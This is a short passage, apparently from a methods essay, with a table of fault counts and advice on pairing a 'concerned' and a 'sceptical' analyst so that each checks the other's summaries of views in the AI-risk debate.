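| Concerned analyst | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Sceptical analyst | 4 | 12 | 16 |

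The two analysts must disagree about at least eight summaries in each column, and each finds three times as many faults in the other side. A comparison of totals would miss this because the totals are identical, and two analysts from the same camp would probably never have discovered it.

The two analysts should finish labelling before they see each other's work, or the first to finish may influence the second's labels. The most credible flags are those an analyst raises against her own side, such as a sceptic's judgement that Andreessen misdescribed Yudkowsky. Where they differ, they can look for a fuller statement of the disputed view or ask the person who holds it. Pairing is less likely to catch mistakes that both camps make. If both analysts take "doomers" to mean people who expect a sudden takeover by a single machine, they may both approve a summary that Yampolskiy would reject.
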